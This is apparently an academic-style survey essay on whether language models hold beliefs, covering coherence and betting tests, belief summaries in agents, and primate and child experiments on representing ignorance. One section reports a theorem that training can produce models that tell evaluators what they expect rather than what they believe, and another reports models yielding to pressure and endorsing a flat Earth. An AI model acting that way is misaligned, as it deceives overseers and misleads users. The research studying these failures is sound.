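Yamin and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, using probabilities. They asked each model how likely it was that a patient had a certain condition, then asked again with a note that they would score the answer by squared error. This rule rewards honest answers, so the note shouldn't change them. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the answers differed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original question without the note. Llama 4 Scout's answers changed much more.

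Sokol and colleagues tested whether language models have core beliefs, meaning commitments that support so many others that people usually keep them even when they can't answer an argument against them. Their candidates were that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The researchers asserted the opposite, waited for the model to object, and then kept pressing it to agree. They appealed to friendship and trust, or argued that a system trained on text can't really know anything, but they never offered evidence about the claim itself.

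The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, holding five conversations for each model and claim. Every model gave way at some point. Appeals to friendship and trust were enough to sway the older group, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat and described a sun circling above it like a lamp. Some of the newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, withstood these appeals and gave way only to more philosophical arguments, such as that a system that can't check its own reasoning has no grounds for rejecting any particular claim. The most resistant models held out until the researchers began describing the models' own debating habits to them.

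The study shows that these failures happen, but not how often. The researchers counted a failure even if it occurred in only one of five conversations, and they counted suspending judgement as a failure even when the model did not endorse the falsehood. They did not test people in the same conversations, and they recorded only what the models said. A student who concedes in a philosophy seminar that nobody can know the Earth is round will still expect a flight from Tokyo to Los Angeles to cross the Pacific. If a model that had given way still planned the route correctly, it would seem to have accepted the flat Earth for the sake of the conversation without believing in it.

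### Responding to evidence

A believer also has to change its mind when the evidence changes. Sokol and colleagues report that in a 2024 test called Belief-R, even large models performed near chance at deciding whether new information should overturn a conclusion. They sometimes changed their answers too readily and sometimes failed to change them when they should have.

Friedman and Duede describe a 2025 study by Jiayi Geng and others that tested whether changes in language models' stated views carried over into their actions. For example, a model might say whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and then choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. Next it debated the issue, faced attempts at persuasion, or read about it. When the researchers repeated the questions, the models' stated views had shifted significantly, and their choices had changed to match. Beliefs ought to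 affect action in this way. The shifts were less clearly reasonable, since a model that adopts a view after hearing one side may just be easily persuaded.

### Do the probabilities fit together?

In the 1930s, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a set of stated probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody could place a set of bets against it that guarantees a profit. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this result to test 15 models' forecasts of a stock's next-day return. They asked about each possible range of returns in a separate conversation.

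In one case, a model gave these probabilities, with returns measured in standard deviations:

- between −1 and 0: 0.4000
- between 0 and 1: 0.3833
- between −1 and 1: 0.8167

The first two should add up to the third, but they come to only 0.7833. Suppose a bettor can buy or sell a ticket for each range at these prices, and a ticket pays a dollar if the return falls in its range. The bettor buys one ticket for each of the two narrow ranges, for a total of 78.33 cents, and sells a ticket for the wide range for 81.67 cents. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a dollar on one of the narrow tickets and pays a dollar on the wide one. Otherwise, no ticket pays anything. Either way, the bettor keeps 3.34 cents, or about 1.1 cents for each of the three dollars at stake.

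The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, a model from August 2025 with freely available weights, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Several much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B. More coherent models tended to forecast more accurately.

Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant remarks to their prompts, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way," and some of these made even GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts about ten times less coherent. The incoherence almost disappeared when they asked about all 14 events in one message. The model can evidently give coherent probabilities when asked for them together, but its answers to separate questions don't seem to come from a single stable set of credences. Random variation can't explain much of the incoherence, because 95% of the model's answers were the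 same in all five repetitions.

The bettor in this test is imaginary and the model never places a bet, so the test measures whether the model's statements agree with one another, not whether it acts on them. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposed using de Finetti's result in this way. It recommends giving the model one role throughout, such as a weather forecaster, because it is unclear whether probabilities given in different roles should agree.

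Yamin and colleagues tested coherence in another way. If a model estimates that a disease affects 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, and that half of all patients smoke, its estimate of the overall rate should be 20%. On such questions, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout usually made much larger errors than a simple statistical model. None of the three was consistently best, and those that did better on these questions didn't tend to act more consistently on the probabilities they stated.

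### Checking a probability against a bet

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder tested whether models' choices match their statements. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three subjects: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might secretly be werewolves in a party game, and social science experiments whose results the models had to predict. Each model answered 16 separate prompts per case. Three asked how likely something was, and the rest asked for decisions.

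One of the patients was a 70-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure. Suppose a model puts his chance of kidney disease at 15%. Other prompts ask whether the model would recommend a bet that wins r points if he has the disease and loses one point if he doesn't. If p is the probability that he has the disease, the bet is worth accepting when r × p is greater than 1 − p, or equivalently when p is greater than 1/(r + 1).

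| Points won if he has the disease | Worth accepting if the probability is above | Average result at 15% | Choice that fits 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | +2.00 | Accept |
| 9 | 10% | +0.50 | Accept |
| 4 | 20% | −0.25 | Decline |
| 2 | 33.3% | −0.55 | Decline |

If the model accepts only the 19-point bet, its choices fit a credence between 5% and 10%. It may not be acting on the 15% it stated, or it may be wary of gambling. Another prompt can help separate these explanations by telling the model to screen the patient if his chance of having the disease is at least 10%. A model that recommends screening but declines the 9-point bet probably puts the chance above 10% and is just cautious about bets. If it accepts the 4-point bet but declines the 9-point one, no credence explains its choices, because the 9-point bet is at least as good whether or not the patient is ill.

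A single odd answer is weak evidence, so Smolin and Wilder looked for a pattern across all the cases. They assumed that all of a model's answers about a case depended on one number, a degree of belief, and that a higher number always made actions such as screening more likely. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the strongest models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions remained accurate for kinds of decision and subjects not used to fit the method. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one made almost no difference.

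Weaker models were less predictable and more affected by how a decision was worded. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B applied different thresholds to decisions with equivalent payoffs, and weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take other actions. GPT-5.6 Terra largely lacked these effects and kept closest to the thresholds it was given.

Yamin and colleagues asked whether models' diagnoses contain information that their stated probabilities leave out. If a stated probability includes all of a model's information about whether a patient is ill, then adding the model's diagnosis shouldn't improve predictions of the truth. In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the diagnosis contained some extra information. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, using it reduced the prediction error by only about 5 or 6% on average, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. *Do Large Language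 Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also found that models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of their chances of success.

These results come close to showing that one state combines with different goals, since the same credence guides choices with different payoffs. But each decision is a single choice about a yes-or-no question, so the results don't show that a model would keep track of the same belief through a long task.

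### Why the tests need a rational standard

Wilder argues in an essay that beliefs can't explain behaviour without some standard of how a rational agent would act on them, because bizarre enough beliefs and preferences would fit anything an agent did. If a model accepts the 4-point bet and declines the 9-point one, an observer could say it believes nine is unlucky or wants to lose. An observer who allows such explanations can't be proved wrong about the model's beliefs, but also can't predict its next choice.

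Yamin and colleagues make this point mathematically. If an agent's preferences can depend on every detail of a case, we can say that it wanted to do exactly what it did for each patient. All its choices then count as rational, even if it has no beliefs about who is ill. They rule this out by letting preferences depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill.

Yamin and colleagues' standard otherwise allows an agent to choose partly at random, and doesn't require the observer to know the agent's goals in advance. The agent's stated probability must contain all the information about the patient that its actions reveal, and its choices must shift consistently as that probability rises. They prove that an agent meets both conditions exactly when its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of some nearly rational agent that believes the probabilities it states. Neither condition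 is enough alone. For example, an agent that states random probabilities and makes random diagnoses meets the first, since its diagnoses reveal nothing about the patients.

An agent can have beliefs without fully meeting a standard of rationality, since people have beliefs and often fall short of it. It is better to treat the standard as a scale. An agent is at the bottom if its answers to one question don't help an observer predict its answers to the next.

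### Beliefs written down before acting

The models in Smolin and Wilder's tests wrote out their reasoning before each answer, so they may have formed some of their beliefs as they wrote. To investigate this, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 produce several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which passage preceded the answer. Answers that followed one passage still helped to predict answers that followed another, though usually less well. This gives some support to the idea that each conversation involves a separate agent, but these agents begin with much in common.

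Some systems require the agent to act on a written statement of its beliefs. In *ABBEL*, Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) designed an agent that first writes a new summary of the situation, based on its previous summary and the latest observation. It then chooses an action from the new summary and the task instructions, without seeing the rest of its history. In the word game Wordle, for example, the summary might list which letters the secret word contains and where they could go.

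Lidayan and colleagues tried this with three models on six tasks, including guessing a secret code, solving a murder and helping a customer with a fault. On most of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well as it did with its full history. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 usually did worse.

The agents' mistakes help show what the summaries do. One agent wrongly assumed that a code couldn't contain repeated characters. Others "remembered" events that had never happened. Errors like these passed from one summary to the next and led to wasted guesses. In the customer service task, an agent would ask a question, hear that the customer wasn't sure, and leave its summary unchanged. With no record of what it had tried, it would then ask the same question again, like the device that keeps lifting the lid of an empty box.

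These summaries represent the world as being a certain way, can be false, and guide what the agent does. They resemble beliefs more than an ordinary diary does, because the agent has no other record of its past observations. An agent that kept its full history could write down one belief and act on something else. But each summary in these experiments served only one task. A stronger test would change the goal and keep the summary the same, for instance by telling the Wordle player to avoid the secret word. The summary also can't contain everything the agent believes, since the agent relies on its language model to know which words exist.

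### An agent that rejects its own conclusion

Epistemic akrasia means believing something while also believing that one isn't justified in believing it. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) imagines an agent that examines some software and correctly concludes that it has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator then warns the agent that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't point to any mistake. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent still believes that the flaw exists.

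A human reasoner usually can't tell which warnings are mistaken, so if most of them are right, it is better to heed them all. It therefore seems obvious that the agent should give up its conclusion. Agolli replies that an artificial agent may be built differently, so that the process that decides which conclusions to keep may respond to signs of good reasoning that the self-assessment can't use.

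Suppose the self-assessment rejects 100 conclusions, 70 of which are defective. An agent that always defers to it discards all 100 and makes the right decision 70 times. If the other process would keep 25 of the 30 sound conclusions and discard 60 of the 70 defective ones, it makes the right decision 85 times. The agent therefore does better by keeping some conclusions it judges unjustified. Agolli also warns against training an agent to make its conclusions and assessments agree, because it might learn to approve of whatever it already thinks. A negative assessment could instead prompt further checks.

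This argument is philosophical and doesn't show that any existing agent works this way. But it is a reason to be cautious about using inconsistency as evidence against belief. If the agent says that its reasoning was probably defective and then reports the flaw anyway, it may have a settled view and be a poor judge of how it got there, though an observer might conclude that it has no settled view.

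### What self-reports can show

The simplest way to find out what a model believes is to ask it, and for some purposes this works well. For the best models that Smolin and Wilder tested, a single stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as all the remaining evidence did. Models may be worse at describing their own behaviour. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports that a language model's stated probabilities of making certain choices differed from those implied by its actual choices. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) says that models can often estimate whether their answers are correct, but that recent research suggests their reported credences break basic rules of probability.

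A harder problem is whether training can guarantee that a model reports its beliefs honestly. Friedl and colleagues prove that it can't under certain conditions. Their main assumptions are as follows:

- The agent has beliefs, in the form of a causal model with the same variables as the real world, and is never wrong about what it directly observes.
- Each question asks for the value of one variable, and the agent and its developers agree on what the question means.
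- The developers can reward answers only on the basis of what they themselves observe.
- The agent is as good as possible at earning the reward in every situation that training covers.

In an example from Friedl and colleagues, an AI reads weather reports and answers questions about sunshine, which the developers can't observe. The developers wrongly assume that every warm day is sunny. An agent that has learned to predict this mistake will get more reward by repeating it than by saying what it believes. Friedl and colleagues prove that whenever evaluators make mistakes that can be learned during training, every agent capable of learning them will say what the evaluators think.

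Removing the mistakes from training doesn't solve the problem if the evaluators would still be wrong in some other situation, like the engineer who would miss a subtle bug. Training may still produce an agent that copies the evaluators.

The theorem therefore shows that training an agent in this way can't guarantee that it will be honest. It doesn't imply that honest agents are impossible or even unlikely, and it doesn't apply to a method that favours honest agents over equally capable copiers. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers might base feedback on evidence from inside the network.

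The test that Yamin and colleagues ran on diagnoses might catch an agent that tells its evaluators what they already think but acts on what it believes, because its actions would contain information missing from its reports. But the test requires researchers to know the truth in a good sample of cases, and evaluators don't know it for the questions that worry Friedl and colleagues most.

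## Experiments on how primates and children represent ignorance

To predict an agent, an observer has to represent it somehow, whether or not it has beliefs. When the robot doesn't know which of three boxes holds the cup, one observer may recognise its ignorance and expect it to search, while another may have no idea what it will do. Neither can predict which box the robot will check first, but only the observer who expects a search represents the robot as ignorant.

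Psychologists have tried to find out which kind of observer monkeys, apes and young children are. Monkeys and apes can't describe what they expect, so the experiments measure how long they look at an event or what they do to get food.

### Awareness relations

Monkeys and apes are good at predicting what individuals will do when they know where something is. A rhesus macaque that has watched a person see fruit go into a box expects the person to reach for that box. Researchers used to explain such results by saying that primates represent what others know and don't know, but not what they believe. In 2016, Alia Martin and Laurie Santos argued that the evidence showed only that primates represent what others know, because no one had shown that primates expect anything in particular from an ignorant individual.

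Martin and Santos proposed that primates use awareness relations, which link an agent to something the observer takes to be true, such as that the fruit is in the left-hand box. If the link is present, the observer expects the agent to act on that fact; otherwise, the observer expects nothing in particular. This is a form of factive mindreading, in which the observer records only which of its own facts another agent also has access to, without representing what the agent believes.

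In the story of Sally's marble, an observer of this kind would link Sally to the marble's place in the basket. The link would disappear once Anne moved the marble, because it was no longer in the basket and Sally hadn't seen where it went. The observer would then have no expectation about where Sally would look. Most three-year-olds do have an expectation, since they say that she will look in the box.

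If an object moves while an agent can't see it, the agent's awareness relation to the object should break, even if the object goes straight back to its old place. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues published a chimpanzee experiment in 2008 that fits this prediction. Two chimpanzees, a subject and a competitor, watched an experimenter hide good food in one of three buckets. While the competitor couldn't see, the experimenter either moved the food to another bucket or lifted it and put it back. Then, while the subject couldn't see, the competitor chose a bucket. The subject could now try a bucket, hoping the good food was still there, or take worse food that was guaranteed.

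The chimpanzees gambled more often than in two control conditions, both when the food had moved and when it was back where the competitor had seen it. Gambling makes sense in the first case, because the competitor has probably looked in the wrong place, but it makes little sense in the second. The chimpanzees acted as if lifting the food had been enough to stop the competitor from knowing where it was.

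### Fruit that moves unseen

Horschler, Santos and MacLean (2019), in *Do non-human primates really represent others' ignorance?*, tested the prediction directly on free-ranging rhesus macaques at the Cayo Santiago field station. They used the fact that animals, like infants, tend to look longer at events they don't expect.

Each monkey watched a small stage with a box at either end. An experimenter behind the stage saw a plastic lemon slide into one of the boxes. A screen then blocked his view, but not the monkey's. For some monkeys, the lemon came out of its box and went back in. For others, the box flipped open and shut, showing the lemon still inside. In both cases the monkey saw the lemon for about two seconds. The screen came down, and the experimenter reached into the box with the lemon or the empty one and held still for ten seconds while a camera recorded where the monkey looked.

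The experimenter had the same information in both versions. He had seen the lemon go into a box, and it was still there. An observer who represented the experimenter's belief would expect him to reach for that box whether the lemon or the box had moved. An observer using awareness relations would expect this only when the box had moved, because the lemon itself had stayed put.

The first experiment tested 144 monkeys and the second tested 199. In the second, Horschler and colleagues replaced the lemon with an apple and reversed the directions the fruit and the box moved, because the lemon had moved towards the middle of the stage, which might have drawn attention to the screen in front of the experimenter.

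| Experiment | What moved unseen | Looking time, correct reach | Looking time, wrong reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fruit | 3.64 seconds | 3.54 seconds |
| 1 | Box | 2.32 seconds | 3.19 seconds |
| 2 | Fruit | 3.62 seconds | 3.63 seconds |
| 2 | Box | 2.36 seconds | 3.65 seconds |

Monkeys looked longer at a wrong reach than at a correct one after the box moved, but about equally long at both after the fruit moved. The first experiment is weak evidence on its own, because the effect of the reach did not differ significantly between these two versions (p = 0.32). In the second experiment, the difference was barely significant (p = 0.04).

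Adults might also hesitate to say that the experimenter knows where the lemon is after it has moved and come back. He is right partly by luck, like the man whose forgotten house key is in his other pocket. But adults would still expect the experimenter to reach for the correct box, and the monkeys apparently didn't.

These results don't show exactly what happens to the link. Horschler and colleagues suggest that a monkey may remember the experimenter watching the fruit go in, but fail to combine that memory with the newer one of the fruit moving out of his sight. They also don't know whether changing the fruit's colour would break the link, or whether the monkey stops treating the experimenter as aware of only the fruit's location or of the fruit altogether.

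A more serious problem is that equal looking has two explanations. The monkeys may have had no expectation, or they may have wrongly concluded that the experimenter no longer knew where the fruit was and would pick a box at random, so neither reach would surprise them. With only two boxes, the experiment can't distinguish attributing ignorance from making no prediction.

### A box that never held the fruit

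To separate these two possibilities, Royka, Horschler and colleagues added a third box behind a partition in *Probing Nonhuman Primate Errors on False Belief Tasks*. The apple never went near this box. An observer who thinks the experimenter might try either of the other boxes should be surprised if he reaches into this one, but an observer with no expectation at all shouldn't be.

In the first of three studies, with 148 macaques, the experimenter watched the apple move from one ordinary box to the other. While a screen blocked his view of those two boxes, the apple moved back, so he had a false belief about where it was. He then reached into the box where he had last seen the apple, the box where it really was, or the irrelevant third box. The monkeys' looking times didn't differ significantly between the three reaches.

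One explanation was that the monkeys did expect him to try the third box, because he had stared at it while the screen was up. In the next study, with 121 monkeys, he first saw the third box open and shut, showing that it was empty, and the screen later hid him completely. The monkeys still didn't look longer when he reached into it.

The monkeys might also have found three boxes too confusing, or been so interested in the moving apple that they paid no attention to the reach. The last study, with 150 monkeys, makes both explanations unlikely. The apple moved the same way, but this time the experimenter saw all of its movements. The monkeys now looked longer when he reached into either box without the apple than when he reached into the one that held it.

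Royka and colleagues conclude that monkeys make no prediction about someone with a false belief. This is the best reading of the three studies, although most of the evidence for it is failures to find a difference. It is odd, however, that the monkeys would make no prediction about the third box, which the experimenter had seen was empty and which had not changed since. If they had lost only the link between him and the apple, they should still have expected him to avoid that box. Royka and colleagues suggest that the monkeys had dropped everything they had recorded about what he knew.

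In some experiments, however, apes and even macaques look in advance towards the place where a person falsely believes an object to be. Royka and colleagues suggest that whatever directs the animals' attention may be weaker than a prediction, so the animals aren't surprised when the person does something else.

### Bonobos pointing for a partner

An animal that represents another's ignorance should be able to act on it. In 2012, Catherine Crockford and colleagues found some evidence of this in wild chimpanzees, which gave more alarm calls about a snake when their companions hadn't seen it. But the callers might have been reacting to their companions' behavior, or might just have been more agitated.

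*Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) describes a more controlled experiment with three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco. Each bonobo sat across a table from a human partner, with three upturned cups between them. A second person hid food under one of the cups while the bonobo watched. If the partner found the food, the bonobo got to eat it.

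The bonobos first learned that a partner who had seen the food hidden would always uncover it, whether or not they pointed. In the test, a barrier stood between the partner and the cups while the food was being hidden. The barrier had a window in knowledge trials but not in ignorance trials. In both kinds of trial, once the barrier was gone, the partner waited ten seconds, looked over the cups twice and wondered aloud where the food was, so this behaviour gave the bonobo no clue about what he had seen.

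Each bonobo had 24 ignorance trials and 24 knowledge trials. The odds of pointing were about 3.4 times as high in ignorance trials as in knowledge trials. At that ratio, a bonobo that pointed in 10 of its 24 knowledge trials would point in about 17 of its ignorance trials. Because there were so few animals, the true ratio could plausibly be as low as 1.5 or as high as 8. The bonobos also pointed sooner in ignorance trials, but this result isn't independent of the first, because Townrow and Krupenye recorded the maximum time whenever a bonobo didn't point.

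When the bonobos pointed, they usually chose the right cup. In a control experiment, Nyota pointed more when an ignorant partner was there than when nobody was, so he wasn't just reaching for the food. Townrow and Krupenye concluded that bonobos can represent a partner's ignorance while keeping track of where the food really is.

### What the bonobos needed to represent

Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, accept that bonobos point to change what a partner does, but deny that this requires representing the partner as ignorant. In their example, a witch has chained you up in a dungeon and left the key outside the window. When a stranger walks past, you bang on the window and point at the key because doing so might get you out, even though you have no idea what the stranger knows.

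A bonobo could reason in the same way. In knowledge trials, it would represent its partner as aware of the food and see no need to point. In ignorance trials, it would represent nothing about his mind and be unable to predict what he will do, so it would point to make him more likely to lift the right cup. Awareness relations would be enough to explain its behavior in both kinds of trial.

Townrow and Krupenye had argued against simpler accounts of this sort on the grounds that the bonobos rarely pointed during the introductory trials, so they didn't point by default and stop only when they noticed that the partner knew where the food was. But the partner had seen the food hidden in those trials too, so a bonobo using awareness relations would also have had little reason to point. The low rate of pointing therefore doesn't count against Royka and Santos's account.

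They propose testing for predictions that only an observer who represents ignorance would make. If the partner were your friend and you knew he was ignorant of your situation, you would expect him to ask what had happened, and you would be surprised if he immediately guessed that a witch was involved. Similarly, an experimenter could hide food in one of 50 places and let someone who doesn't know where it is find it on the first try. This should surprise an observer who represents the person as ignorant, because the chance of guessing correctly is only 2%.

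| What the observer represents | Points to the food? | Expects the partner to look for information? | Surprised by a correct first guess among 50 places? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner knows where the food is | Has no need to | No | No |
| The partner doesn't know where the food is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing about what the partner knows | Yes | No expectation | No |

Pointing alone can't distinguish the last two rows, but the other columns can. In *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye agree that their experiment alone can't rule out the objection and endorse the proposed tests. They still prefer their own interpretation, that the bonobos pointed because they predicted an ignorant partner probably wouldn't find the food. They think this fits better with other evidence that apes can represent false beliefs.

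Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, doubts that the bonobos needed to represent anything about the partner's mind. In the introductory trials, they had learned that food came without pointing, and the knowledge trials were almost the same. In the ignorance trials, a bonobo that didn't point would get food only about a third of the time, so it could have learned that pointing got it more food there. Or it might have learned from earlier dealings with people that pointing usually helps. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign of learning during the experiment, which counts against the first explanation but not against learning before the experiment began.

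Tauzin also cites contrary results from his own team, who gave apes and human infants a task they hadn't practised. Both could adjust their pointing to indicate where an object was, but only the infants used it to give more relevant information to someone who was ignorant or had a false belief. Those studies had many more participants than the bonobo experiment. Townrow and Krupenye reply that apes usually deal with experimenters who already know where the food is, so they only need to point clearly. Their own bonobos had first learned that the partner would help if he knew where to look. That preparation may explain the difference, but it also allows Tauzin to explain the bonobos' results by learning.

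### Apes and false beliefs

The evidence that apes represent false beliefs also bears on how they represent ignorance. If apes represent only awareness relations, they should treat a partner with a false belief and an ignorant partner alike, because neither partner is aware of the relevant fact.

In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) tested 34 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. A man put an object in a box, and an assistant later moved it to another box. With both boxes locked, the man tugged at the first box, now empty, and the apes could unlock either one. If he hadn't seen the move, he presumably wanted the object, so it would help to unlock the other box. If he had seen it, he presumably wanted the empty box open for some other reason.

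The apes chose the box with the object in 76.5% of trials when the man had a false belief and 53.1% when he had seen the move. Horschler and colleagues report that the apes also chose at chance when the man didn't know where the object was. So the apes treated a man with a false belief differently from an ignorant one, which awareness relations can't easily explain. But as Horschler and colleagues point out, the apes treated an ignorant man and a well-informed one the same way, so it is unclear how well they understood what the informed man wanted.

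Townrow and Krupenye suggest that apes may represent more than monkeys do, and humans more than either, which would reconcile much of the evidence. But the existing data may not settle what any one species represents. *Multiple representational theories explain non-human primate perspective-taking* reports that computational models based on different theories can account for published results on what primates think others can see.

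### Ignorance means getting it wrong

Children can answer questions, so it should be easier to find out what they expect of an ignorant person. In experiments Ted Ruffman published in 1996, a child watched a sweet go into a box, while a doll only received a message about which sweet it was. Ruffman asked what colour the doll would think the sweet was. Children tended to say the doll would get the colour wrong whenever it hadn't looked in the box.

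They seemed to follow a rule that someone who is ignorant will get it wrong. Psychologists call a similar rule perceptual access reasoning, and it can produce the right answer about Sally without any thought of what she believes.

Saxe (2005), in *Against Simulation*, used systematic errors to argue that we don't predict other people by recreating their beliefs in our own minds. A child who really imagined not having seen the sweet would have no reason to favour the wrong colour and would more likely guess, so children's answers would be mixed. A consistent error suggests that children are applying a general but mistaken theory of how minds work.

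The rule that anyone who missed an event will get it wrong would also explain a strange pattern in children's development. In one kind of test, someone hides an object and leaves. Another person takes it out, thinks about putting it elsewhere, and puts it back. Three-year-olds and six-year-olds expect the first person to look in the right place. Many children in between don't, even though they can now answer correctly about Sally. If they are using this rule, they will expect both Sally and the first person to look where the object isn't.

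This test is very similar to the one in which the macaques' fruit moved out and back. But a child who follows the rule makes a definite, though wrong, prediction, whereas the monkeys seemed to make none.

Another explanation is that children of this age suspect a trick because the answer seems too obvious. In 2017, Nese Oktay-Gür and Hannes Rakoczy found that the same children did better when the story also included someone with a false belief, which gave the question a clearer purpose. Horschler and colleagues doubt that anything similar explains the monkeys' failure, because the correct reach should have been just as obvious after the box had moved as after the fruit had moved.

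There is also direct evidence against the rule. In *Children do not follow the rule “ignorance means getting it wrong”*, Friedman and Petrashek (2009) concluded that children don't apply it generally. Friedman and colleagues had earlier tested the related idea that children equate seeing with knowing, and found that children sometimes attributed ignorance or a false belief to someone who had been able to see. So children seem to have several ways of thinking about ignorant people, and which one they use depends on the situation. *Ignorance = doing what is reasonable* found that children begin to take an agent's past experience into account at age five or six.

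Children who don't follow the rule may still not understand ignorance. Suppose 100 children have to say which of two boxes an ignorant person will open. If they all follow the rule, nearly all will name the empty box. If they all understand that the person is guessing, they may guess too, and about 50 will name each box. But the answers will also split evenly if the children have no expectation and pick a box only because someone asked. Asking them whether the person will look for more information would be more revealing, for the same reason that Royka and Santos want to ask this about bonobos.

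### Not knowing as a negation

In *Knowledge before Belief*, Phillips and colleagues argue that representing what others know is more basic than representing what they believe. In a commentary on that paper, *Ignorance matters*, Royka and Jara-Ettinger (2021) object that Phillips and colleagues treat the ability to represent ignorance as coming with the ability to represent knowledge. They think the ability to represent ignorance may need a separate explanation.

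They argue that perhaps the simplest way to represent Anna's ignorance of where the cup is would be to negate the thought "Anna knows where the cup is." An observer may be able to have that thought but not negate it. Studies suggest that young children can't yet negate their thoughts, and that other primates have at best a weak ability to do so. If so, these children and primates might be able to represent knowledge but not ignorance.

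A missing awareness relation is like a blank next to Anna's name in a school register. Someone reading the blank can't tell whether Anna is away or the teacher hasn't called her name yet. They could tell if the teacher had written "absent."

But negation wouldn't be enough to predict what an ignorant agent will do. An observer who represents only that Anna doesn't know where the cup is can predict that she won't go straight to it, except by luck, but not what she will do instead. Royka and Jara-Ettinger point out that the observer also has to work out whether she will look for information and how she will improve her chances while uncertain. They cite evidence that young children don't expect ignorant people to seek information, even when those people need it. They also criticise experiments that compare a knowledgeable agent with an ignorant one, because an observer can pass by representing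 only knowledge, as in the bonobo experiment.

The argument from negation depends on observers using negation to represent ignorance. An observer might instead imagine Anna opening each box in turn and treat all of these actions as possible. Keeping several possibilities in mind may be just as hard, but it wouldn't obviously involve negation. Royka and Jara-Ettinger themselves allow that the ability to represent ignorance could develop independently of the ability to represent knowledge. They also allow that Phillips and colleagues may be right that the two can't be separated. In that case, the failures so far would reflect the difficulty of the tasks.

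### From one missing fact to no beliefs

All the ignorant agents in these experiments were people, animals or dolls that the observer could take to have beliefs about other things. For example, the bonobos' partner knew that there was food under a cup and that the bonobo wanted it. The experiments therefore concern ignorance of a particular fact, and they can't show whether any observer can represent an agent with no beliefs at all, although infants in other experiments have watched moving shapes and machines.

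If ignorance is a negation, an observer needs a much more general negation to represent the device that lifts lids at random as having no beliefs. In "Anna doesn't know where the cup is", the negation covers one piece of knowledge. For the device, it would have to cover any belief about the cup, the boxes or anything else. An observer limited to awareness relations can't represent this. It would attribute no such relations to the device, but it would also attribute none to a stranger it had only just noticed, so it couldn't distinguish an agent with no beliefs from one whose beliefs it hadn't yet represented.

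An experiment could test for the difference by showing an observer either an ignorant person or the random device opening an empty box and then opening the same box again. An observer who has no expectations about the person or the device should not be surprised in either case. One who treats the device as merely ignorant should be surprised when it reopens the empty box.

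## Formal models of what an observer can represent

Whether an observer should be surprised when a device reopens an empty box depends on what the observer can represent. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have built formal models of this. In most of them, the observer describes an agent by listing the possibilities the agent considers, sometimes with a probability for each. This gives the observer no obvious way to describe an agent that considers nothing.

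### Credences for everyone

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) models how people infer what someone believes and wants from the path that person takes. In one animation, a student leaves his office to get lunch. He can see a Korean food truck, but a building hides the other parking spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, sees a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had thought a Mexican truck was probably behind the building, although none appeared in the animation.

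The model reaches the same conclusion by inferring the agent's credences and preferences from its behaviour. It assumes that an agent sees whatever is in its line of sight, updates its credences as probability theory requires, and usually acts in the way that best satisfies its preferences given its credences, allowing for the effort of walking. The observer starts with many hypotheses, each combining initial credences with preferences, and treats them as about equally likely. It then works out how probable the observed path is under each hypothesis, and shifts its confidence towards the hypotheses that make the path more probable.

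Sixteen people rated the agent's beliefs and desires in 73 animations. The model's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version in which the agent always knew where the trucks were couldn't predict the belief ratings at all. A set of simple cues, such as which truck the agent moved towards, did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but much worse on desires (0.62). This is good evidence that people reason about beliefs and desires together, at least when the agent seems to have both.

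But every hypothesis in the model includes credences. The observer can suppose that the student is certain, mistaken or completely unsure, but not that he has no beliefs about trucks. Interpretation maps have the same feature, which is why they could assign a belief to a doorstop.

### An even spread or a random choice

These models represent ignorance by giving every possibility the same probability. In *Using Inverse Planning and Theory of Mind for Social Goal Inference*, Tauber and Steyvers (2011) showed 28 students animations of a cop and a robber in a small building and asked them which one was moving. In their model, an agent that hasn't yet looked around gives every room the same probability of containing the other agent. When the mover had a clear view of the other agent and went towards it, the students overwhelmingly said the mover was the cop. They were much less sure when a closed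 door blocked the mover's view. The model that took account of doors as well as the direction the agent faced matched their answers best.

An even spread is hard to tell from random action. Baker and colleagues allow for mistakes by assuming that the probability of each action is proportional to

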